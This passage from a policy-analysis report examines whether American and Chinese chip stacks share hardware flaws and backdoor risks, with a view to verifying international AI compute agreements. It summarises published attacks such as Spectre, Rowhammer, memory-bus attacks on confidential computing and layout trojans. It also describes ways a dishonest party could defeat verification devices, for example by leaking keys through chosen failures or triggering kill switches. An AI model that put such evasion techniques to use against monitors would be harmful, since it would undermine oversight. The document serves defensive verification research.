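New algorithms do not necessarily bring independent weaknesses. Both SM2 and ECDSA use elliptic curves, so a general method for solving the underlying mathematical problem, such as a large quantum computer, would break both. Their signature formulas are also related. Let *d* be the private key, *k* a random number that the chip uses once, *r* a number that the chip computes from *k* and publishes, and *h* the hash of the message. All calculations are modulo a fixed prime *n*. Then the other half of the signature,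 *s*, is

ECDSA: s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d)

SM2: s = (1 + d)⁻¹ × (k − r × d).

The ECDSA and SM2 formulas both invert a secret number, a step marked by the exponent −1. The EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's chips arose because the time this step took varied with the secret number. A maker that used the same variable-time routine for SM2 could also expose the private key. SM2 therefore protects better against weaknesses specific to ECDSA than against weaknesses in code that both algorithms use.

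China's trusted-computing standards began with the trusted cryptography module, a counterpart to the TPM that uses Chinese algorithms. A newer standard describes a trusted platform control module, which is supposed to start before the main processor and check the computer's firmware itself. A TPM instead records measurements that the firmware sends to it during start-up, so if the earliest firmware is corrupt, it can send false measurements. If a system had both a TPM and a control module, on separate chips, an attacker would have to defeat two different start-up procedures. Some Chinese chips, such as those from Nationz, support both the international TPM standard and Chinese algorithms.

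Hygon's confidential computing feature combines Chinese cryptographic algorithms with an American design. AMD's processors have a feature called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in which a small security processor manages keys and the chip encrypts the memory of each virtual machine. Hygon adapted it as China Secure Virtualization (CSV), replacing the usual algorithms, such as AES, with SM2, SM3 and SM4. A break in AES would leave Hygon's encryption intact, but a mistake in how AMD's early security processor handled commands might affect both companies' chips, because changing the algorithms does not change that part of the design.

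Huawei's approach for Ascend seems to depend less on American hardware. In 2024 its researchers described Ascend-CC, a system that keeps a model and its data encrypted until they reach the accelerator, so the server's main processor never handles them unencrypted. The accelerator also attests to its own software. Nvidia's confidential computing has the same purpose, but its early versions relied on protected virtual machines on an Intel or AMD processor. If Huawei builds Ascend-CC as described, a flaw in those processors would weaken Nvidia's protection without affecting Huawei's.

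### Separating, or a branch of the same tree?

Some people who follow the industry conclude from this evidence that export controls are forcing China to build an independent stack. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) portrays Chinese chipmakers as struggling towards self-reliance, and the falling market shares of Nvidia and of foreign factory tools support this view. Others conclude that China's stack is still not separate from the American one. ABC News puts this most bluntly, stating that no single country can build an advanced AI chip on its own.

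Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Export controls act on supply, so their supporters and critics ask what China could still make if deliveries stopped. A verifier cares whether Chinese and American chips share faults, which can be a separate matter from whether China depends on foreign suppliers. If ASML stopped servicing SMIC's machines, Chinese chip production would suffer badly, but those machines do little to give Chinese and American chips the same backdoor. If Hygon lost all contact with AMD, its processors would still contain circuits derived from AMD's designs.

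The American and Chinese stacks are most separate in new accelerators. A verifier that owns one accelerator from each of the four big designers outside China depends on a single foundry, TSMC, for all four. Adding an Ascend 950 with a SMIC processor and CXMT memory would add a second foundry and another memory maker, which a fifth brand made by TSMC could not do. Adding an Ascend 910C with TSMC dies would not add a foundry. The controls helped create this difference, because without them Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC.

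Older, simpler chips may be even easier to separate. Security chips like Infineon's are made on much older processes than accelerators, and SMIC and Hua Hong can make these chips in volume. China could therefore produce its own security chips, and probably controllers for network taps, without the processes that make advanced accelerators so difficult to produce. Chinese design tools are also closer to adequate for older processes.

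The American and Chinese stacks have common origins in design tools, AI software and licensed processors, where the same code or circuits can be present on both sides. The same is true of chips already in data centres, since new export rules will not remove the TSMC dies from a Huawei 910C.

The export controls have also made verification harder by giving companies good reason to hide some of their purchases. Huawei obtained TSMC dies through another company and some of its memory through smugglers. Chinese lithography developers somehow acquired lenses that Zeiss says it sells only to ASML. Lists of suppliers have therefore become less reliable, even as they have become more important. A verifier that wants to know whether an Ascend chip is independent of TSMC would have to take samples apart, as TechInsights did.

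| Layer | China's position in 2026 | Fault that it could share with the American stack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Domestic for Ascend and Cambricon, with foreign ancestry in some others | Similar mistakes by separate teams, or a flaw in licensed circuits |
| AI software | Domestic CANN with American open-source frameworks | Bug in a common framework |
| Foundry | Mainly SMIC for new Ascend chips, TSMC for many older ones | Defect or implant from TSMC, in older chips |
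| Factory tools and materials | Dependent, with a growing domestic share | Printing defect or interrupted supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | Part domestic, part stockpiled or smuggled | Faulty or altered Korean memory |
| Packaging | Domestic companies with many foreign machines | Implant by a packager that serves both sides |
| Design tools | Dependent, with domestic tools for older processes | Unwanted change to the layout |
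| Hygon and early Zhaoxin processors | Derived from AMD and VIA designs | Old error in the original circuits |
| Kunpeng, Phytium, Loongson and XuanTie processors | Domestic cores with foreign or foreign-influenced instruction sets | Similar mistakes from a common specification |
| Cryptographic algorithms | Domestic | General attack on elliptic curves |
| Confidential computing | Derived from AMD at Hygon, Huawei's own design for Ascend | Old error in AMD's security processor, for Hygon |

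## Which hardware flaws have appeared across different makers?

Intel, AMD and Arm design their processors separately, yet in January 2018 researchers announced that chips from all three companies had the same type of flaw, Spectre. A related flaw, Meltdown, announced at the same time, affected most of Intel's processors but none of AMD's. Separate design therefore prevents some shared flaws but not others. In the cases below, the makers shared a technique, a kind of memory cell, an assumption about attackers or an earlier design.

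### A technique that every fast processor uses

When a program's next step depends on data that has not yet arrived, a fast processor guesses the step and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed its cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses. A Spectre attack provokes a wrong guess that makes the processor handle secret data, then works out the secret from the changes in the cache.

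The three companies had all sped up their processors in the same way, and their designers had all treated discarded work as harmless. They had not copied a faulty circuit from each other. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers likewise made the same choice separately, which was to compare cosines.

Researchers are still finding new versions. Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes one that affects virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. A program inside a virtual machine can influence the processor's guesses for the software that manages that virtual machine. The affected processors include several generations from Intel, AMD's whole Zen series, and Hygon's chips. *CCX* (2026), a proposal for protecting programs on Arm processors, relies on new hardware features that limit such attacks, but it warns that most hardware countermeasures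 have proved insufficient over time on both Intel and Arm.

A verifier would worry most about signing keys. Programs the prover runs on a processor that holds an attestation key might be able to extract the key. Adding a second processor from a rival maker would force the attacker to adapt the method, since speculative execution differs between designs, but would not remove the weakness.

Simpler processors are often safer from these flaws. Linux developers treat processors that do not speculate as unaffected by the whole group. Google's copy of the Linux source code also lists some of Arm's small cores, such as the Cortex-A53, as safe from Spectre v2, which makes a processor mispredict where a program will jump next. Two simple processors from one maker could therefore be a better choice against these flaws than two fast ones from rival makers.

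### Memory cells that disturb their neighbours

Rowhammer is a flaw in DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program activates one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it, and some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. An attacker can use these flips to corrupt data or gain control of the machine.

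The first large study, published in 2014 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, found such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. The errors had a common physical cause, as cells interfered with each other more when manufacturers packed them closer together.

Graphics memory is vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested three Nvidia products for 30 hours per memory bank (a section of a memory chip). It found eight flipped bits across four banks of the A6000, a workstation card. It found none in a laptop RTX 3080 with the same type of memory, or in the A100, a data-centre accelerator with HBM.

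A year after those eight flips, Lin and Qu (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards, including the A6000. Their attack worked even with error correction switched on. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flip, but the attack caused double and triple flips that the memory could not repair.

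None of those four cards uses HBM, so the best evidence for data-centre accelerators is still the clean result on the A100. That test used the older, much weaker attack and covered only one generation of HBM, so it is not good evidence that current accelerators are immune.

Less is known about Chinese memory. CXMT's cells work on the same physical principle as Samsung's or Micron's, so there is no reason to expect them to be immune to bit flips. But how easily their bits flip depends on cell spacing and each chip's built-in defences, so results from Korean or American memory cannot show how vulnerable CXMT's memory is.

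The memory cells most vulnerable to Rowhammer are in different places in each chip, even within one model, because they result from tiny variations in manufacture. This helps a verifier, because an attacker who wanted two devices to report the same false result would have to map the weak cells in each one and find flips with matching effects. So although many makers share this weakness, it would rarely make their devices fail in the same way at the same moment. Rowhammer also requires the attacker to run a program on the device, which a verifier can forbid more easily on a network tap than on an accelerator.

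### Confidential computing assumes that nobody touches the memory

Intel and AMD separately developed rival confidential computing technologies, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both encrypt a virtual machine's memory and attest to its software.

In 2025 researchers broke security protections from both Intel and AMD by connecting a small device between the processor and its memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, cites two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a third, WireTap, which targeted SGX, an older Intel technology. The equipment cost less than $1,000 for TEE.fail and about $50 for Battering RAM.

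Intel and AMD shared this flaw because both used simpler encryption to protect the hundreds of gigabytes of memory in a server. With this encryption, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so anyone who can watch the wires between the processor and memory learns when data repeat. TEE.fail used such patterns to recover signing keys. Stronger protection would change the encrypted value every time the processor writes to memory and check that nobody has put an old value back. Intel's early version of SGX did this, but only for a small amount of memory, because the checks become slower and take up more space as memory grows.

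Both companies responded that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks. That position is reasonable when the customer rents a server from a large cloud company, which has little to gain from tampering with its own machines. As with EUCLEAK, it gives little reassurance when the prover owns the building that houses the hardware.

These findings also matter for Nvidia's accelerators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checking a protected Nvidia system needs two signed statements, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the accelerator about itself. The accelerator releases the session keys only after the whole chain of signatures passes verification.

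According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the accelerator, and can fully configure the accelerator. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the result to be reliable, therefore includes the Intel or AMD processor. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could present an ordinary virtual machine as a protected one, and a genuine statement from the accelerator would not reveal the deception. The TEE.fail researchers used keys they had stolen to undermine Nvidia's protection in this way.

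A verifier that alternated between Intel and AMD servers would gain almost no protection against this attack. Keeping people away from the memory would work better. Designers of attestation schemes often assume this has been done. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for certifying the properties of AI models with Intel's TDX and Nvidia's H100, explicitly excludes attacks on the memory wires. That assumption holds only if an enclosure keeps attackers out, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the engineering problems still to be solved.

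Other attacks on confidential computing need only software, and these have less often affected both makers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites eight papers on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX. WeSee, from 2024, misused a notification that exists only in AMD's design. Heckler, from the same year, worked on both products because both let the untrusted host interrupt a protected virtual machine. These counts are a poor guide to which product is safer, since SEV-SNP reached the market earlier and researchers have had longer to study it.

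Hygon's switch from AES to the Chinese algorithm SM4 would not help against an attack on the memory wires if Hygon kept AMD's encryption scheme. That scheme encrypts the same data in the same way each time, which is a weakness with any cipher.

### What Hygon inherited from AMD

Hygon's licensed copy of AMD's Zen design offers an unusually direct test of shared ancestry, because Linux developers keep a public record of which processors need which repairs. A 2026 copy of that code on Codebrowser marks AMD's family 17h, which covers Zen 1 and Zen 2, as having four newer flaws. Hygon's family 18h has the same four:

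- Retbleed, in which the processor can wrongly guess where a piece of code will return to when it finishes;
- Inception, a later attack on the same kind of guess;
- cross-thread return predictions, in which two programs sharing one core can receive each other's guesses;
- VMSCAPE.

Intel processors have two of the four flaws, Retbleed and VMSCAPE. AMD's next family, which includes Zen 3 and Zen 4, also has two, Inception and VMSCAPE. By this measure, Hygon's processors resemble AMD's early Zen chips more than AMD's later chips do.

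The cross-thread flaw is the clearest sign of a common origin. The Linux kernel document *Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions* lists only two groups of affected processors, AMD's family 17h and Hygon's family 18h. It attributes the flaw to how these chips divide a 32-entry prediction table between two programs. A separate team would be unlikely to reproduce that detail by chance.

Linux developers assumed some of the similarities they recorded between Hygon and AMD processors, but Hygon's own engineers have confirmed many of them. Wen (2018), in *x86/bugs*, wrote that Hygon's first processor had the same speculative execution as AMD's family 17h, and Wen confirmed in 2023 that the Inception flaw also affected Hygon.

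Hygon's chips, made under a licence from AMD, also inherited ordinary design mistakes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-64172* (2026) describes a fault in AMD's Zen 1 silicon that can leave a virtual processor waiting for a wake-up signal that never comes. The fault can make a virtual machine hang, but it leaks no data. Linux developers extended AMD's workaround to Hygon's chips in July 2026, ten years after the licence.

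Hygon's processors, which descend from AMD's, get fixes late. AMD and the researchers who found Inception disclosed it in August 2023, and the Linux fix for Hygon's processors followed in September. In *Linux Now Mitigating Hygon CPUs For Inception/SRSO Vulnerability*, Phoronix expressed surprise at the delay, since the fix needed only one added word. Until then, Linux left Hygon's processors unprotected against a flaw that attackers could read about in full.

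A newer AMD flaw suggests that AMD's and Hygon's processor lines are diverging. Transient Scheduler Attacks, made public in 2025, affect Zen 3 and Zen 4 but not the earlier family that Hygon's design came from. Hygon's processors are probably unaffected, but this can't be confirmed from the Linux code, which checks only AMD chips for this flaw. Linux's record also treats Hygon's family 18h as a single group, so it doesn't show whether Hygon has fixed old flaws in its newer models.

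### An Arm flaw in Huawei's own cores

Huawei designs its own Kunpeng cores, but they share at least one flaw with Arm's, which Spectre-BHB exploits by manipulating the processor's record of recent branches. Arm disclosed the attack in 2022, and Intel disclosed a version that affects its own processors the same year.

Yang (2025), in *[PATCH] arm64*, added HIP09, a Huawei server chip, to the Linux list of cores that need protection from Spectre-BHB. The list already included Arm's Cortex-A76, Cortex-A77 and Neoverse N1. In December 2025 Yang, who works for Huawei, proposed the same protection for the TSV110, the core in the Kunpeng 920. Yang's *Handling Kunpeng Chip ARM Spectre-BHB (CVE-2022-23960) Issue* links these repairs to Arm's 2022 flaw, so the standard version of Linux lacked this protection for the Huawei chips for more than three years. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43261 kernel* (2026) records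 that the TSV110 flaw received its own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities only in May 2026.

This case resembles Spectre more than Hygon's inheritance. Huawei's Arm licence covers only the instruction set, and Intel's processors have the flaw even though they aren't derived from Arm's designs. But Huawei used finished Arm cores in earlier server chips, so its engineers knew Arm's designs well and may have borrowed ideas from them.

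Kunpeng did avoid some flaws. Google's copy of the source code lists Kunpeng's TSV110 core as safe from Spectre v2, which affected several of Arm's own cores. Linux developers also exempt the TSV110 from their defence against Meltdown.

There is much less evidence about Phytium, the other Chinese designer of Arm server processors. After the changes in Anderson and Morse's *CVE-2025-37948*, Linux assumes that any Arm core not on its lists is vulnerable to Spectre-BHB. It would protect an unlisted Phytium core even if no one had tested it, so the protection is not evidence of a flaw.

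### Flaws that stayed with one maker

Meltdown, like Spectre, uses speculative execution, but it depends on a more specific design choice. Processors are supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading the operating system's memory. Intel's processors checked for permission but let later steps briefly use the forbidden data before the check took effect, which left traces in the cache. AMD's processors did not pass the data to later steps. A few of Arm's cores, including the Cortex-A75, had the same flaw as Intel's processors.

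A buyer with one Intel server and one AMD server in 2017 would have been protected from Meltdown on the AMD machine, but Spectre would have affected both. The Linux code also exempts AMD's Zen processors and Hygon's processors from seven other flaws that affect Intel's.

China's two x86 makers also differ from each other. Hygon's chips are vulnerable to Spectre v2 but not to Meltdown. LeoLiu-oc (2021), writing for Zhaoxin, obtained a Linux exemption from Spectre v2 for its newer processors, but Linux has no general exemption from Meltdown for them. A Hygon chip and a Zhaoxin chip may therefore be a more diverse pair than a Hygon chip and an early AMD Zen chip, even though the first pair comes from one country.

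GhostWrite, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany announced in August 2024, had an even narrower reach. It gives an attacker full access to the physical memory of a computer with Alibaba's XuanTie C910 processor (Michely 2024, *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*). The only remedy is to switch off the vector extension, a set of instructions that process many numbers at once. *GhostWrite, a Serious Flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 and C920 Cores* reports that the C920 is also affected and warns that any fix would greatly slow the processors.

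The flaw was in Alibaba's own, non-standard version of those instructions. According to Vumetric's *Faulty instructions in Alibaba's T-Head C910 RISC-V CPUs* (2024), neither the RISC-V specification nor other companies' RISC-V chips have the flaw. Two other XuanTie cores, the C906 and C908, had separate flaws. If a verifier had paired a C910 with almost any other processor, an attacker would have needed a second, unrelated flaw to control both.

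Hardware diversity also helped CISPA researchers find GhostWrite, a flaw in the C910 processor. They ran the same instructions on different RISC-V processors and compared the results. The C910 stood out because the others did not have the flaw. The same method would have missed a flaw that every tested processor shared.

### The flaws by design lineage

The table combines these findings. "Yes" means a flaw affects at least some processors in a lineage. "No" means the maker or Linux developers have ruled it out, or the flaw depends on a part the processors lack. A question mark means the answer is unknown.

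| Flaw | Intel | AMD Zen 1–2 | Hygon | AMD Zen 3–5 | Zhaoxin | Arm's own cores | Kunpeng 920 | Phytium | XuanTie C910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre v2 (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Meltdown (2018) | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Spectre-BHB (2022) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Retbleed (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
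| Cross-thread return predictions (2023) | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Inception (2023) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| GhostWrite (2024) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks (2025) | No | No | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| VMSCAPE (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Memory-wire attacks on confidential computing (2025) | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

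The Intel and AMD columns contain one question mark in 30 cells, compared with 33 in 50 for the five Chinese lineages. Researchers found most of the flaws by studying Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which are easy to buy and are used in most of the world's computers. Hygon's column is the fullest of the five mainly because anyone who studies AMD's early Zen chips also learns about Hygon's.

For the same reason, counting flaws would be a bad way to choose a supplier. Phytium has no "Yes" in the table and Intel has six. That difference reflects how much attention each has received at least as much as how well each is designed.

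Even the Linux record needs careful reading, because its default varies by flaw. Developers assume that an x86 processor is affected by older flaws such as Meltdown unless it is exempted, but unaffected by newer ones such as Retbleed and Inception unless it is listed. Zhaoxin isn't listed for any of the newer flaws, so Linux applies none of those defences to its chips, whether or not anyone has tested them. Linux wrongly treated Hygon chips as unaffected by Inception for this reason until September 2023. The table therefore shows a question mark where a status is only a default, except for Intel and AMD, whose engineers help keep their entries up to date.

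A "Yes" in two columns is much stronger evidence than a "No" in one, because it proves that the two lineages can fail together, while a "No" applies to only one known flaw. A verifier could resolve some of the question marks fairly cheaply by buying Zhaoxin, Phytium and XuanTie processors and running the published tests on them. Those tests would cover only flaws that researchers first found elsewhere. Finding a mistake unique to a Phytium core would take the kind of original research that researchers have done on Intel's processors since 2018.

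## Do rival national stacks protect each side from the other's backdoors?

The flaws that Intel, AMD, Arm and Hygon processors share are accidental, but backdoors are deliberate, and rival governments have little reason to coordinate theirs. If an American device and a Chinese device check the same data and report the same result, an attacker would have to control both to fake it. Hardware from both countries could therefore be much harder to corrupt than hardware from four American brands.

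The benefit differs from that of ordinary redundancy, though. Suppose China is the prover and wants to hide a forbidden training run. Its own device will report whatever China wants, so China only needs to fake the American device's report to produce a match. If China has a 5% chance of secretly taking over the American device, it has a 5% chance of faking the match, not 5% of 5%. The Chinese device adds nothing to American security, but it allows the Chinese government to accept the result too, because an American device on its own could leak secrets or falsely report violations.

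A device from a third country adds security. If China also has an independent 5% chance of taking over that device, its chance of faking a three-way match falls to 0.25%.

Governments that rely on this arrangement should keep backdoors out of their own devices, because a rival may find them. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a former American standard for generating random numbers. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced a number in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, a change that could let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

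### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor in the H20, an AI accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a translation by TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking their location and shutting them down remotely. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Nvidia also wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should not have such controls in future.

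The suspicion had some basis in American politics. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. The bill also called for a study of further features, which could include slowing a chip down, but it did not demand a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the episode with the Clipper chip of the 1990s. That chip, which the NSA backed, would have given the government access to encryption keys in consumer devices, and foreign companies responded by advertising alternatives without it.

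Nvidia could deny the accusation but not disprove it, because there is no known way to show that an advanced chip contains no backdoor. The same location check that would help an American verifier confirm where a chip is could also look like a tracking device to the Chinese government.

Three recent proposals try to get around this distrust by giving each side a device of its own.

### Two processors that must agree

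In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) start from an AI chip with a small "guarantee processor" beside it. The processor can certify what the chip has done or stop it from breaking a rule, and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both.

Two blocs that distrust each other could each design and manufacture their own guarantee processor to a common specification. All the data would pass through both processors, and a separate mechanism would compare their outputs. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. A Chinese backdoor that falsified a report would then fail, because the false report would not match the American processor's correct one. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device, as long as the blocs did not collude.

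The comparing mechanism is a weak point because anyone who could reach it could make it ignore a mismatch. Both blocs therefore need to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one made by each bloc. A Chinese attacker might know how to open the Chinese enclosure but would still have to get through the American one.

They also suggest that the blocs could exchange enclosures, with the United States making those for AI chips in China and China making those for chips in the United States. Each bloc would then have a strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open. A secret way to open them would be of little use to the maker, which would have no access to the chips inside.

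Exchanging the guarantee processors themselves would be much riskier. Some versions have an operating licence, a permission that the AI chip needs to keep running. If the United States made the only guarantee processor on China's chips, it could use a deliberate flaw in the licence system to restrict those chips.

### A gateway whose output both sides can recompute

The network gateway from Cankaya and colleagues sits between a data centre and the outside world. It sends the verifier hashes of the traffic, and five steps are meant to stop either side from adding a hidden message:

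1. The prover and the verifier jointly generate random numbers in advance.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message. It uses the random numbers where a network protocol needs unpredictable values, and zeros for padding. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of each group of packets.
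4. The prover's equipment receives the hashes and, like an active tap, sends them on as a fresh light signal with its own timing.
5. Optical splitters give the prover a copy of the hashes before this last step and give the verifier's processor a copy afterwards.

The random numbers come from a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and sends a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit before seeing the other's number.

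The splitters need no chips. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together so that one beam of light divides into two. Both governments can examine a splitter under a microscope, which they can't usefully do with a processor.

The gateway protects the prover well even if the verifier's processor is full of backdoors. The prover has the same traffic and can recompute every hash, so it would notice if the processor sent anything except the correct values. The verifier's protection depends more on guards and inspections, because the gateway can't detect data that leaves by another route, such as a hidden radio.

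Nobody has yet tested a complete gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built active wardens that work at the higher speed, but they assumed that one party controls and trusts the device.

### Three computers in a guarded room

Hashes show that the prover has not changed its records, but someone still has to check what the records contain. To do this, Cankaya proposes an auditing environment inside the prover's data centre with at least three separate computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts another. The computers have different hardware, software and supply chains.

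Splitters send the data behind the verifier's chosen hashes to all three computers. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the AI work and determines whether that work followed the rules. The verdict leaves the room only if all three agree. In an ordinary audit, the verdict might contain only the hashes that passed.

Re-running AI work takes powerful accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to rule out backdoors. Cankaya therefore divides each computer into an untrusted accelerator, which does the heavy calculation, and a small, simple chip, which compares the result with the prover's claimed answer. The chip gives the accelerator the inputs but not the claimed answer, so a corrupt accelerator has no access to the false answer it would need to produce. However, a prover that had planted the backdoor might be able to hide that answer in the inputs, so the accelerators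 should still come from different makers.

The verifier's computer handles the prover's models and customer data in readable form, so a leak there would be the most dangerous. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. But the environment might fit in three server racks, so the prover could guard it far more strictly than an entire data centre.

| Design | Job of the rival devices | What both sides must trust | What a disagreement stops |
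|---|---|---|---|
| Paired processors | Control an AI chip | Comparing mechanism and enclosures | The AI chip |
| Gateway | Hash traffic and remove hidden messages | Splitters and control of other exits | Acceptance of the disputed hashes |
| Three computers | Re-run samples of the AI work | Splitters, one-way links and the guarded room | One audit result |

### Failing on purpose

Devices from rival countries protect against false results much better than against deliberate failure. In all three designs, a single device can prevent agreement by giving a wrong answer or no answer.

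With paired processors, a backdoor in one processor could act as a kill switch. Suppose the American processor on a Chinese AI chip gives a wrong output whenever it receives a particular message. An American agent might be able to send that message as an ordinary question to a public chatbot. The two processors' outputs would then differ, and the chip would lock. Aarne and Petrie write that each processor blocks the use of backdoors in the other, but this is true only of backdoors that need the outputs to match. The lock itself would give each bloc a way to shut down the other's chips, which is what the Chinese regulator feared about the H20. A delay before locking would give the owner time to replace a processor, but it would also give a cheater time.

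The auditing environment is safer in this respect. A disagreement there holds back one result while the data centre keeps working.

Deliberate failures can also leak information. If failures are rare and the verifier can see which audit failed, each failure can leak more than one bit. Suppose the computers perform 1,000 audits a day and the prover tolerates one failure a day. The choice of which audit to spoil carries log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits, so the verifier's computer could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 26 days. The prover could reduce the leak by releasing results once a day and reporting only the number of failures, but the verifier would then have trouble investigating them.

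A dishonest prover can use the same trick at the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. The prover could send out about 1,000 bits a day by choosing where each failure cuts off an answer. That is far too little to leak an AI model but enough to leak several encryption keys. They propose looking for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, having the warden add fake failures. Small variations in the AI's answers could leak more, depending on how exactly other computers can reproduce those answers.

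Both sides therefore need a limit on failures, and Cankaya recommends agreeing on one in advance. The limit is hard to choose because more complex equipment has more genuine faults. It needs a looser limit, which lets a saboteur cause more failures without exceeding it. A patient cheater could stay just below the limit and let the other side get used to ignoring errors.

When the limit is exceeded, the two governments have to work out who is responsible. Repeating the audit would clear up a random error, but a device with a backdoor could behave correctly the second time. A third computer helps, because if two answers match, the computer that gave the different answer becomes suspect. This isn't proof, since the third party may be working with one of the others. Cankaya wants an investigation procedure that reveals more information at each step until investigators can tell malice from malfunction,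 but he doesn't specify the steps.

### National devices with foreign parts

Each side's protection depends on having one device that its rival can't control. That is difficult when American design tools help lay out Chinese chips and a Chinese company packages some AMD chips. If the United States could alter a Chinese processor through a design tool, it could make the American and Chinese processors in a pair give the same false output. The Chinese government would see the two devices agree and have no reason to investigate.

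Under Cankaya's strict standard, a government should distrust every processor that its own country did not manufacture and assemble, even after an inspection. It should also distrust foreign software unless someone has mathematically proved it correct.

Few current products meet this standard. An American verifier could not rely on a network tap that uses an AMD FPGA made by TSMC in Taiwan. It might be able to rely on one that uses an Altera FPGA made by Intel, depending on where Intel manufactured and packaged the chip. China could probably meet the standard with simple security chips. Neither country is likely to have a wholly domestic accelerator soon, which is a good reason to keep accelerators out of the part of the system that each side has to trust.

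The signal processors in optical transceivers are another difficulty. Cankaya expects that making one secure enough for even a single government would take years, so his design lets each side watch the other's signals through splitters. Each government still needs to trust its own receivers.

The third party may be the hardest to find. South Korea, Japan and several European countries can manufacture simple chips, but the Chinese government might regard all of them as American allies. A country without foundries would have to buy its supposedly independent computer from someone else. Suppliers within one country can also conspire with each other. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards institute NIST, proposes a method for analyzing this type of threat.

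### Why factory implants are hard to find

The alternative to rival devices is one device that both sides trust. The two sides would have to agree on the design and then confirm that the factory had followed it, which may be the harder task.

A saboteur has options besides altering the silicon's doping. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the survey by Ilhan and colleagues also covers malicious circuits from outside suppliers and swapping one piece of silicon for another during packaging.

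A small change to a chip's logic can be invisible under a microscope. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared electron microscope images of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into a chip. The cells came from four manufacturing processes, from 90 to 28 nanometres. In the 28-nanometre process, five pairs of cells with different functions looked identical. Many of the most similar pairs were opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a signal between 0 and 1, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

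The researchers then used such pairs to sabotage the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges, and no wires had to move. One person with access to the files on their way to the foundry could make the change.

Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture these chips. Electrical tests could reveal some of the swaps, as could imaging that shows the chemical doping, although imaging a whole chip would be expensive. Their simple backdoor would also become obvious as soon as a program did something the processor should have forbidden, while a backdoor with a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

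Designers can also defend against this particular attack by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and avoiding them, which has little effect on the chip's size or speed. A jointly designed chip could follow that rule from the start, but the rule would not stop a foundry that altered the cells themselves.

### Testing one chip in a thousand

Because detailed imaging destroys a chip, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing only about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some of those. The formula for random checks of records also works here. If inspectors test a fraction *p* of all chips and an attacker has altered *n*, the chance of sampling at least one altered chip is

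1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%. The result depends heavily on how many chips the attacker needs:

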